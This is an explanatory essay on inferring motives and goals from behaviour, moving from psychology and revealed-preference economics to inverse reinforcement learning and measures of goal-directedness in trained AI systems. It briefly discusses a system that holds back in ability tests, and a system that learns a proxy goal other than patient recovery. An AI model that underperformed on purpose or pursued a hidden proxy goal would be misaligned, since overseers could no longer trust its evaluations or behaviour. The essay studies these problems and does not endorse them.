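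People who help Elaine do so altruistically if they think of her as somebody else and want her to be spared for her own sake, even if they feel they have a lot in common with her. The same is true of the man who unwittingly tries to help his own reflection.

Cialdini found that empathy made no difference to helping once he took oneness into account. Batson and colleagues identified several problems with his methods and ran two experiments that avoided them. In those experiments, empathy clearly contributed to helping.

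### When a new explanation is a rescue

Whenever Batson ruled out one selfish motive, somebody proposed another. Not all of these new explanations are suspect. Smith and his colleagues proposed shared joy because the earlier experiments had overlooked it, and they said it would count against their explanation if people helped even when they expected no news. This was a fair revision, but it became less fair when they set aside the result of their planned comparison and relied on another analysis, even though a failed check gave them a reason to do so.

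The Stanford Encyclopedia's own proposal is that people might befriend Janet in secret because they fear God's punishment. Many people believe that God knows what they do, even when sealed envelopes hide it from everyone else. They may also believe that God is more likely to punish them for ignoring someone they feel sorry for.

This explanation implies that empathy should have much less effect on people who don't believe in such a God, which researchers could check by asking participants about their beliefs. If unbelievers helped just as much as believers, and a defender replied that deep down they all believe, he would be rescuing the theory rather than revising it, unless he could offer some way to detect this hidden belief.

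A hedonist can also combine several explanations. Perhaps each person helps partly to avoid guilt, partly to avoid blame and partly to cheer up, and so still helps when one of these rewards is removed. The objection has some force because most of the experiments removed only one or two rewards at a time. But if each reward contributed to helping, removing it should usually have reduced helping a little. Larger versions of the experiments could look for these small reductions. Batson thinks no combination of the known explanations fits the evidence, but the small samples make it hard to be as sure as he is.

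Batson's argument is weaker when he quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that whatever remains after we eliminate the impossible must be the truth, because concern for others is not the only explanation that remains. A student might offer to meet Janet because she wants, for its own sake, to do what is right or to follow some norm she grew up with. Like Williams's madman, she would be neither an egoist nor an altruist, so the encyclopedia describes Batson's case for altruism as unfinished. His case against hedonism is stronger, since the student's desire would also refute hedonism.

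### What happens when the rewards stop

Batson tested what people want at the moment they help. In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Slote suggested that theories of learning might support egoism in another way. Suppose people start with a few selfish drives, such as hunger and thirst, and acquire every other desire because rewards link it to those drives. We could then stop the rewards and see whether the acquired desire fades, which psychologists call "extinction". If every acquired desire faded, our higher motives would depend on our selfish ones even in adulthood.

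Mill's miser is a good subject for this test. Suppose his government withdraws his coins, which contain no valuable metal, so that they can never buy anything again. If he throws them out that afternoon, he wanted them for what they could buy. If he still counts them every evening ten years later, Mill was right that he no longer wants them as a means to buying things.

In an intermediate case, he might keep counting his coins for a year or two and slowly lose interest. This would show that his love of money needed an occasional reward to last, but not that he loved money for the sake of the reward. A purely instrumental desire should vanish as soon as he believes the coins are useless, but his would have outlasted that belief. How quickly a desire fades is therefore better evidence of its object than the fact that it fades.

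Mill thinks that a miser enjoys having his coins, so even a miser who counted them for ten years would not refute his view. A test would have to keep the enjoyment and take away the coins, perhaps by offering the miser a drug that would leave him just as contented without them.

Research on small children offers a little evidence about kindness. In Warneken and Tomasello's studies, toddlers crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped, even when they had to leave a new toy and when their caregivers were away. There is also some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help. This would be surprising if they helped only for rewards, although earlier praise could still have taught them to help. The philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz would count a desire for someone else's good as altruistic even if the child had learned it through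 rewards, but they put it in a separate class because of its selfish source.

### Wanting without liking

Mill claimed that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact. Testing this claim requires a way to measure pleasure other than by seeing what people want. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found one in rats. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. Berridge could therefore judge how much a rat liked a taste separately from how hard it would work to get it.

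Kent Berridge found that rats' motivation to eat can change without a change in how much they enjoy food. He called the motivation "wanting" and the enjoyment "liking". Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made no effort to eat and would have starved without help, but they still licked their lips normally when someone put sugar in their mouths. Electrical stimulation of part of the brain made other rats eat much more without any sign that they liked the food more.

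If the same is true of people, it counts against Mill's identity claim, since two things that vary separately cannot be one fact. It is less of a problem for a hedonist like Bentham, who can say that people pursue what they *expect* to enjoy, and that an addict who craves a drug he no longer enjoys may still expect to enjoy it. But if an addict craves the drug while fully expecting to feel nothing, the hedonist has to deny either that this craving is a desire or that it is an ultimate one. He might say that the addict wants relief from the craving, but that would not explain why the addict had the craving in the first place.

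The philosopher Carolyn Morillo used research on the brain's reward system to defend hedonism. Rats will repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains, even when they get no food or water for it. Morillo took this to suggest that pleasure, which she identified with an event in the brain's reward system, is always our ultimate motive, and that we want food or friendship because they cause it.

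The philosopher Timothy Schroeder interprets the same science differently. He thinks the reward system responds to things that a person wants, such as food or the safety of her child, and sends a signal that helps her learn how to get them. The signal is part of how the brain pursues these things, and she need not be pursuing the signal itself. Morillo's argument resembles the inference that Butler blocked, because an event can regularly follow success without having been the aim. Berridge's results weaken Morillo's argument further. If dopamine drives wanting more than liking, activity in the reward system is poor evidence that someone is enjoying herself, let alone that she is pursuing enjoyment.

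### Parents and natural selection

Sober and Wilson thought that evolution gives a better argument against hedonism than Batson's experiments do. They distinguished two meanings of "altruism". Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it reduces an organism's own reproductive success and increases that of others, so even a creature with no mind can behave altruistically. A mother who looks after her children is usually not an altruist in this sense, because her children are her reproductive success. She may still be a psychological altruist if she ultimately wants them to be well.

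If natural selection favours parents who look after their children, it may have produced this care in either of two ways. It could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, so that a mother who believes her child is in danger acts at once. Or it could have made parents hedonists, so that the same belief makes a mother feel bad, and she helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better.

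Sober and Wilson argued that a parent who helps her child only to make herself feel better is less reliable than one who wants the child's welfare for its own sake. The hedonist's care depends on extra steps that can fail. She may not feel bad enough to help, or she may find that a drink or a walk makes her feel better than tending a crying baby does. An ultimate desire for the child's welfare takes no more energy to maintain, and it would have been no harder to evolve, since a creature that can want to feel better can presumably also want its child to be safe. They concluded that natural selection probably gave parents at least some ultimate concern for their children, alongside their desire for pleasure.

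Stephen Stich and his colleagues replied that a hedonist could be a reliable parent. Sober and Wilson assume that experience could correct a mother's belief that helping her child will make her feel better, but natural selection might have built that belief in so firmly that no experience would change it. A mother who could never believe that a drink would make her feel as good as helping her child would look after him just as dependably as one who loved him for his own sake.

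Their reply seems right, since evolution often works by such indirect means. People eat because they are hungry and food tastes good, and they did so long before anyone knew about nutrition. But to decide which kind of parent we are descended from, we would have to know how firmly people hold these beliefs about their own feelings. Batson's method suggests we could find out by offering a worried parent something that would end the worry but leave the child in danger.

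## Whether every set of choices fits some utility function

Batson changed people's situations to find out what they ultimately wanted. Economists often ask the simpler question of whether some utility function *rationalises* a person's choices. A function does this if she always chose the best available option according to it.

We can easily find a utility function that fits any single choice by giving 1 to whatever the person chose and 0 to everything they turned down. Lincoln's rescue of the piglets gets 1 and staying in the coach gets 0, so the rescue maximised his utility. If he had stayed in the coach, we would have swapped the numbers. We could do the same for a man who burns down his own house. We could also find a reward function for any policy by scoring 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

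Finding a utility function that fits gets harder when someone chooses more than once. If a woman takes tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, tea would need both a higher and a lower number than coffee. But Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a function giving every option the same number will always work. Under this function, the woman is indifferent between all drinks, so whatever she takes is as good as anything else she could have had. Unless we restrict the function, no set of choices could show that a person is not maximising utility.

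### Sen's objection

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen asked why economists kept describing people as egoists when many economists did not believe it. Francis Edgeworth had written in 1881 that the first principle of economics is that self-interest alone moves every agent. Yet he thought that real people were mostly "impure" egoists.

Part of Sen's answer is that economists can define a person's interests so that everything he does serves them. If he takes *x* when he could have had *y*, they say he has "revealed" a preference for *x*, and they build his utility function from such preferences. On these definitions, Sen writes, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". A single-minded egoist, a raving altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility in what he calls an "enchanted world of definitions". Sen notes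 that Butler was already arguing against this approach in the 1720s.

The definitions are harmless if "utility" means only a number that describes choices. But they do not show that a mother who goes hungry to feed her children is acting in her own interest, because her choice may be a compromise between her own welfare and other things she cares about. Sen adds that we can learn what people prefer in ways besides watching them choose. He recalls a Calcutta University examination question that asked students to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom they would choose.

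Sen did not think the economists' theory was completely empty. It requires a person's choices to be consistent, and he granted that this requirement has "surprising cutting power". But we can tell whether two choices are consistent only once we have settled what the options are.

### A buyer who contradicts herself

Suppose a woman has £5 a day to spend on apples and pears. On Monday apples cost £1 a kilo and pears £2, and on Tuesday the prices are swapped.

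| Day | What she buys | Cost | What she could have bought instead | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 kg apples, 2 kg pears | £5 | 2 kg apples, 1 kg pears | £4 |
| Tuesday | 2 kg apples, 1 kg pears | £5 | 1 kg apples, 2 kg pears | £4 |

Each day she buys more of whichever fruit costs more, though she could have bought the other day's bundle for a pound less. If she were indifferent between all bundles, her purchases would still maximise her utility. To rule this out, economists usually assume she prefers more fruit to less.

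On Monday, she could have bought Tuesday's bundle and spent the remaining pound on another kilo of apples. She would prefer that larger bundle to Tuesday's because it contains more fruit, but she chose Monday's bundle instead, so Monday's bundle must have a higher utility than Tuesday's. On Tuesday, she could have bought Monday's bundle and an extra kilo of pears, so by the same reasoning Tuesday's bundle must have a higher utility than Monday's. Both cannot be true, so no fixed utility function that always assigns higher utility to more fruit fits both purchases.

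### Afriat's theorem

Economists call the general form of this test the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let *p*ᵗ stand for the prices on occasion *t*, *x*ᵗ for the bundle someone buys then, and *p*ᵗ·*x* for the cost of a bundle *x* at those prices. We can then define two relations:

*x*ᵗ R *x*ˢ if *p*ᵗ·*x*ᵗ ≥ *p*ᵗ·*x*ˢ

*x*ᵗ P *x*ˢ if *p*ᵗ·*x*ᵗ > *p*ᵗ·*x*ˢ

R means that she bought *x*ᵗ when she could have afforded *x*ˢ, and P means that she could have afforded *x*ˢ with money to spare. Her purchases satisfy GARP if they contain no loop of the form

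*x*¹ R *x*² R … R *x*ᴷ and *x*ᴷ P *x*¹,

where the numbers label any of her purchases in any order. If she prefers more to less, a loop like this would mean that *U*(*x*¹) ≥ *U*(*x*²) ≥ … ≥ *U*(*x*ᴷ) > *U*(*x*¹), so *x*¹ would have to be better than itself.

Anyone who maximises a utility function that increases with quantity will therefore satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some such function rationalises all of them. The function can also be continuous and concave, meaning roughly that it has no sudden jumps and that extra fruit never becomes more valuable as she gets more of it. Dziewulski and his co-authors point out that continuity and concavity add nothing we could test, because purchases that fit any utility function that increases with quantity also fit one with these two properties.

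In symbols, GARP holds exactly when we can find a number *u*ᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

*u*ˢ ≤ *u*ᵗ + λᵗ *p*ᵗ·(*x*ˢ − *x*ᵗ).

Here *u*ᵗ is the utility of the bundle she bought on occasion *t*, and λᵗ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to her then. On each day, the woman buying fruit could have bought the other day's bundle for £1 less, so the inequalities become *u*² ≤ *u*¹ − λ¹ and *u*¹ ≤ *u*² − λ². Since both λs are positive, each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

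Now suppose that on Tuesday she had bought one kilo of apples and three of pears, which also costs £5. She could not have afforded this on Monday, so there is no loop. The numbers *u*¹ = 0, *u*² = 1 and λ¹ = λ² = 1 satisfy the inequalities, and Afriat's method then produces a utility function for *a* kilos of apples and *b* kilos of pears:

*U*(*a*, *b*) = the smaller of *a* + 2*b* − 5 and 2*a* + *b* − 4.

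Monday's bundle has a utility of 0. Any bundle she could afford that day makes the first expression 0 or less, so she could not have done better. Tuesday's bundle has a utility of 1, and any bundle she could afford that day makes the second expression 1 or less, so again she could not have done better. The function rationalises both purchases, but we worked it out from two receipts without knowing whether she likes pears.

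### Redescribing the options

A defender of utility maximisation can still argue that the woman who bought more of the costlier fruit was maximising utility, by treating a bundle bought on Monday as a different option from the same bundle bought on Tuesday. Perhaps her utility was *a* + 2*b* on Monday and 2*a* + *b* on Tuesday. She would then have preferred more fruit to less on both days, and each purchase would have been the best she could afford.

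This function equals her bill at each day's prices, so it would fit anything she bought as long as she spent all her money. If we give every occasion its own utilities, purchases on different occasions can never conflict, and GARP rules out nothing except leaving money unspent.

Some redescriptions are reasonable, however. Sen observes that people like variety, so someone who ate pears on Monday may want apples on Tuesday without being inconsistent. Tastes also change, and he thinks this is often hard to tell apart from inconsistency. The woman might also have been buying presents and wanted her friends to see that she had chosen the expensive fruit. In that case, she was choosing how generous to look as well as how much fruit to give.

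The philosopher John Broome asked which redescriptions are legitimate. One of his examples is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to violate transitivity, the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you must prefer A to C. Maurice replies that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, whereas staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. If these are two different options, he can rank all four without a loop:

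home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Maurice's reply is sensible, but anyone with circular preferences could make a similar one. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* discusses Broome's worry that redescribing options in this way can make even a basic requirement like transitivity vacuous.

Broome suggested treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. On this rule, the date on a bag of fruit would not normally count, but someone would have to decide whether looking like a coward does. This is a problem for what Broome calls a moderate Humean in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), who holds that no single preference is irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but that some combinations of preferences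 are. To apply the rule, she would have to say that some preferences are irrational on their own.

The mathematics does not determine which redescriptions to allow. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the person choosing, and so provides no way to judge whether the description is legitimate.

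We can test whether Maurice's explanation is true, which is a different question from whether he is rational. If he goes mountaineering only to avoid looking like a coward, he should stay at home when nobody will learn that he had the chance to go. We can also test whether the woman has different tastes on Mondays by checking whether her purchases next Monday are consistent with this Monday's. But if her defender says that her tastes belong only to Monday 5 October, no later purchase could count against the claim.

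On the wide reading of Mill, anything a person wants for itself counts as part of her happiness, just as an economist can make anything she buys count as her best option by redescribing her options. Mill's defender could make his theory testable by listing the parts of her happiness in advance, and the economist could do the same by listing her options in advance. Even then, GARP would not test the narrow reading, on which people want for its own sake only what pleases them. GARP tests whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, and they can be consistent even if she is miserable.

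Sen thought a poll of economists would find some who believed no evidence could refute this theory, some who believed evidence could refute it but so far had not, and some who believed it was plainly false. Their disagreement is less surprising if the economists have different restrictions in mind.

### Measuring what a theory rules out

Even with fixed options, a test can be too easy to pass. Suppose the woman with the two budgets spends all her money each day by choosing at random, with every combination that uses up her budget equally likely. She violates GARP only if, on both days, she buys less than 1⅔ kilos of whichever fruit is cheaper that day. This has a 1/3 chance of happening each day, so the chance of a violation is 1/9. Someone choosing at random would pass eight times out of nine, so we should not be impressed by a shopper who passes.

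Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand?*, describe this as a well-known problem with such tests. When people pass, it may be a triumph for economic theory or a sign that "almost anything goes". To tell the difference, they use a measure of predictive success due to the economist Reinhard Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*:

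predictive success = share of subjects who pass − share of possible data that would pass

A theory that permits everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, because all subjects pass and so would all possible data. If 80 per cent of subjects pass a test that only 30 per cent of possible data would pass, the theory scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. A theory scores below 0 if people fit it less often than random choices would. In the fruit example, the highest possible score, with every shopper passing, is 1 − 8/9, or about 0.11. A longer series of purchases, with budgets that cross in more places, would make a high score possible.

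### Giving money away

In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), the economists James Andreoni and John Miller tested whether people who give money away do so consistently. They asked 176 volunteers from economics courses to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous other person, and varied how much a token was worth to each person. One question gave a subject 60 tokens, each worth one point if she kept it and two if she passed it on. A point was worth ten cents, so passing on a token cost her ten cents and gave the other person twenty. On another question, a token was worth three points to her and only one to the other person, so giving the other person ten cents cost her thirty.

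Each subject answered eight or eleven such questions in one sitting, and the experimenters then picked one question at random and paid out the money. This design reduces both problems Sen raised, because a subject's tastes had little time to change and she had no reason to choose differently for the sake of variety when only one answer would count.

Of the 176 subjects, 18 violated GARP. To see how demanding the test was, Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 people who chose at random. With eight questions, 78.1 per cent of these simulated people violated the axioms, and with eleven questions 94.7 per cent did. We can use these figures to work out predictive success:

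| Number of questions | Subjects who passed | Random choosers who would pass | Predictive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 129 of 142 (0.908) | 0.219 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 29 of 34 (0.853) | 0.053 | 0.80 |

A smaller share of subjects passed the longer test, but the theory scores higher on that test because passing it by luck was much harder.

These scores depend partly on what we count as possible data. Real people do not choose uniformly at random, so Andreoni and Miller also simulated people by drawing each answer from those their subjects had given. These simulated people passed more often, so using them lowers the scores to about 0.67 and 0.71, which are still far above 0.

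In 14 of the 18 cases, the violations were also tiny, and moving a choice by the smallest amount would have removed them. Andreoni and Miller considered only three subjects seriously inconsistent, so more than 98 per cent passed by this more lenient standard. But more of the random choosers would pass too, so we cannot put 98 per cent into Selten's formula alongside the random choosers' pass rates under the strict standard.

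People are not always so consistent. Andreoni and Miller cite an earlier study by Aurelio Mattei in which people chose among eight goods on twenty budgets. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants violated GARP.

Andreoni and Miller's subjects were consistent, but they did not all want the same thing. Three simple utility functions exactly described 43 per cent of them:

- Forty subjects kept everything, as if utility were their own payoff.
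- Twenty-five always made the two payoffs equal, as if utility were the smaller of the two.
- Eleven gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them, as if utility were the sum of the two payoffs.

The theory that everyone maximises only their own money does badly here. It scores about 0.23, because only 40 of the 176 subjects fitted it exactly and almost no random chooser would. The theory that each person maximises *some* utility function does much better, but it doesn't specify a goal that they all share.

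Subjects also gave more when they had to give up less for each point the other person received. When they had to give up three points, they passed on an average of 8 out of 40 tokens. When they had to give up a third of a point, they passed on 12.8. In a review also titled *Giving According to GARP*, Eckel concludes that people respond to the price of giving much as shoppers respond to the price of goods.

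The 34 subjects who answered eleven questions were also tested on whether people always prefer more money. The experimenters fixed how many tokens each person would get and let the subject decide what every token was worth, up to ten cents. With 10 tokens for herself and 130 for the other person, a subject could take $1 and let the other person have $13, or lower the value to six cents and leave them with 60 cents and $7.80. Eight of the 34 lowered the value on at least one question, usually when the other person was due to get more. No utility function that always increases with each person's money fits these choices, although Andreoni and Miller could fit four of the eight subjects with a function that allows for jealousy.

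### Why consistency does not reveal the motive

Andreoni and Miller conclude that "altruism is rational". By this they mean that a well-behaved utility function can describe how people give money away, not that the givers ultimately want anyone else to be better off.

Any of the 25 subjects who always divided the money equally may have cared about the other person, valued fairness for its own sake, or wanted to avoid feeling guilty afterward. If a subject's guilt grew as the smaller payoff shrank, avoiding guilt would lead to exactly the same choices as a love of equality, and the same utility function would describe both. More questions about tokens would not help us distinguish between these motives as long as they all led to the same answers.

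The subjects who kept everything are no easier to interpret. One of them might have planned to give her winnings to a famine charity. The function that describes her depends only on the two payoffs in the experiment, so it would be the same if she planned to spend the money on herself.

Sen complained that economists expected a single ranking of options to serve too many purposes. A passage from his essay, which the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, lists four: reflecting a person's interests, representing his welfare, summarising what he thinks should be done and describing what he actually does. Andreoni and Miller's functions are good descriptions of what subjects do, but a subject who hands over half the money because she thinks she ought to may rank the options differently by her own welfare.

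To learn about her motive, we would need an experiment like Batson's. Andreoni and Miller mention two "double blind" studies, designed so that not even the experimenters could tell who had given what. People in them gave away an average of 9.2 and 15 per cent of the money, compared with 23 per cent in Andreoni and Miller's own experiment when a token was worth the same to both people. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that some people give partly because of what others might think of them. Some people still gave when nobody could find out, perhaps to avoid guilt.

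## Inferring a trained system's goal from its behaviour

Economists look for a utility function that fits a person's purchases. Similarly, in *inverse reinforcement learning*, computer scientists look for a reward function under which a system's behaviour would be the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped to use the method to teach machines skills from examples of skilled behaviour, and to find out what reward a natural system is maximising.

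A system's goal is hard to infer from its behaviour mainly because many reward functions fit the same policy. If every action earns a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, since none does better than any other. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that this reward function is a possible answer whatever the system does. It is the counterpart of the utility function that gives every drink the same number.

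To choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, Ng and Russell preferred the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This criterion excludes the zero reward, under which every policy does equally well. But it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that have given the same scores in every situation the system has met.

### A coin at the end of a corridor

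Suppose engineers train a system in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 3 and earns a point for touching a coin, which is always in cell 5. Cell 5 also has a mark painted on the floor. After training, the system always moves right until it reaches the end wall. (The example is a simplified version of a test that researchers ran with a video game called CoinRun.)

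The agent's goal might be to get the coin, to reach the marked cell, or to move right. All three fit everything it did in training, so we have to change the corridor to tell them apart.

| Supposed goal | Training | Coin moved to cell 1 | Coin in cell 1, corridor extended to cell 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes right | Goes left | Goes left |
| Reach the marked cell | Goes right | Goes right | Stops at cell 5 |
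| Move right | Goes right | Goes right | Continues to cell 9 |
| Do whatever it does | Fits any result | Fits any result | Fits any result |

We can distinguish the first goal from the other two by moving the coin. If the system still goes right, we can lengthen the corridor to test whether it was heading for the mark. The goal in the last row fits the results of both tests, but we can't use it to predict where the system will go.

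Even a system that walks to cell 9 might have the goal of reaching any wall. We could check by starting it beside the left-hand wall, where a system with that goal would stay put. As with Batson's experiments, someone can usually think of another possible goal, but this kind of uncertainty shrinks with more tests. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in a wide enough range of environments would identify its reward function, apart from harmless differences such as doubling every reward.

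### What an agent wants and how well it pursues it

Inferring a goal from the corridor tests requires assuming that the system is good at getting what it wants. A system that walks away from the coin may still want it but be bad at finding it, perhaps because it learned in training that coins are always on the right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot resolve this. They were thinking of machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their theorem covers any agent. They divide the agent into a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy π:

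*p*(*R*) = π

The planner contains all of the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. An observer sees only π. The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner makes this equation true. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

Suppose our system goes to the coin wherever we put it. All of these descriptions fit:

| What it wants | How it chooses |
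|---|---|
| To get the coin | It takes the best action |
| To avoid the coin | It takes the worst action |
| Nothing, since every reward is zero | It acts as it does whatever the rewards |
| To do whatever it does | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

The coin-hater that always chooses the worst action by its own standards makes exactly the same moves as the competent coin-lover in every corridor we could build, so testing the system in more environments wouldn't tell us which one it is. Knowing that the engineers rewarded it for collecting coins wouldn't tell us either, because both would have collected the same number of coins in training.

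It is natural to reply that the coin-hater is a ridiculous hypothesis and that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that simplicity does not help either. They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue roughly as follows:

1. Any planner and reward function that fit the policy will produce it when we combine them, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy itself.
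2. We can build the silly explanations from the policy with a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the reward and do this". They are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation of a human being has to specify his biases in detail, so it is more complicated than the silly ones.

To support the third step, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible explanation has to cover how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It also has to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. In one study, people gave different answers about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

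Armstrong and Mindermann call this third step a conjecture and argue for it mostly qualitatively. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol. The third step may not hold for a simple trained system, which might have no elaborate biases to describe. But the coin-hating explanation does not depend on the third step. We can turn any explanation into its opposite by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner, which adds almost nothing to the program. A preference for simplicity therefore gives us almost no reason to think the system likes coins rather than hates them.

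Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour also requires an extra premise, one that we cannot get by watching the agent. But the comparison is a little misleading, because what an agent wants is a fact about the agent, not a value judgment.

### What further assumptions can settle

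People judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's goals.

A common assumption is that agents are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and make small mistakes more often than large ones. This works when the mistakes are random. But if a man buys cigarettes every day and regrets it every evening, an observer who assumes only random mistakes will conclude that he does not want to quit.

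*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies richer assumptions to language models playing games with a partner. The method assumes a general form for the model's utility function, how the partner will respond, and how the model plans ahead, then estimates the unknown numbers in the utility function from the model's choices. The paper acknowledges that the same action can have a different value under different planning or partner assumptions, even if the preferences stay the same. For example, a model that refuses to share might be selfish, or it might be generous but expect its partner to cheat.

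Another approach measures ability separately. Tom Everitt and colleagues first estimate what a language model can do in controlled tasks, then check whether it uses those abilities when a larger task requires them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this could in principle distinguish a system that cannot reach a goal from one that is not trying. But the method assumes that the system was trying during the ability tests, so a system that held back in them would look incapable when it was only unwilling.

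Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much we could predict about a system's behaviour under some strong assumptions. They assume that the system acts on an internal model of the world, that it chooses the action this model implies is best, and that the model is right about the effects of its actions in the conditions where we have observed it. They also assume that we can observe the utility it is maximising. Even then, we would not know how it expects its actions to turn out in new conditions.

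In the main example from Bellot and his colleagues, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. We know how patients fare under each, and how often each result goes with a certain level of blood pressure. Doctors then consider using the system for patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level. Bellot and his colleagues describe two internal models that fit all the earlier data equally well. In one, A helps 80 per cent of the new patients and B helps 20 per cent. In the other, A helps 40 per cent and B helps 80 per cent. We therefore cannot tell which treatment the system would choose.

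Without the data, the difference between A's success rate and B's, as the system estimates it, could be anything from −1 to 1, but the data narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range had been above zero, we could have been sure that the system would not choose B. Watching the system in several environments can narrow the range further.

These bounds answer only part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because they assume that the goal is known and the system is competent. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that has learned to maximise something other than the patients' recovery. If we know nothing about how its measure of success relates to recovery, the range goes back to −1 to 1 and we can't rule out either treatment. If we can assume that its measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when a patient does well, the range is −0.64 to 0.82, so we still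 know less than when we could observe the goal directly.

### Dennett's intentional stance

The coin-lover and the coin-hater behave identically everywhere, so we might wonder whether there is any real difference between them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do, an approach he called the *intentional stance*. It is most useful when the system is too complicated to predict from its physical parts or its design. We can predict that a chess computer will protect its queen, for instance, even if we know nothing about its circuits.

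Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Whether or not the bear has that belief, this description helps us anticipate how bears will behave as the climate changes. Saying that the system in the corridor wants the coin is similarly useful if it helps us predict where the system will go when we move the coin. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at eighteen degrees is less useful, because we could get the same predictions from the thermostat's simple rule.

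On this view, we should not worry about the coin-hater. Saying that the system hates coins adds no new predictions, so we can use whichever description is easier to work with. Lincoln's case is different, because whether he would take the pill depends on whether he was concerned for the pigs or wanted peace of mind.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, summarise Dennett's view as roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. This goes further than saying we should attribute a goal to a system only when doing so helps us make predictions. Someone could accept Dennett's advice about when to attribute goals and still think that a system either has a goal or doesn't.

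### Scoring a mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a formula called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese to its left or right, and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The supposed utility function *U* gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. To predict the mouse from this goal, we also need to know how good it is at pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of skill, and for each level use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume as little else as possible. When there is only one decision, this policy chooses action *d* in situation *s* with a probability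 proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of *d* in *s*).

The number β represents skill. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably. The score for a policy π is then

MEG(π) = max over β of the average of [ log *q*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ],

where *q*(*d* | *s*) is the probability that the prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, and *n* is the number of available actions. We average over the mouse's real behaviour and use the β that predicts it best. If there are several decisions, we add up their scores.

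For this mouse, the best β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes the predicted chance of moving towards the cheese 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

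A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would distinguish mice that like cheese from mice that dislike it, but only by assuming that agents move towards what they want, which is the assumption Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need.

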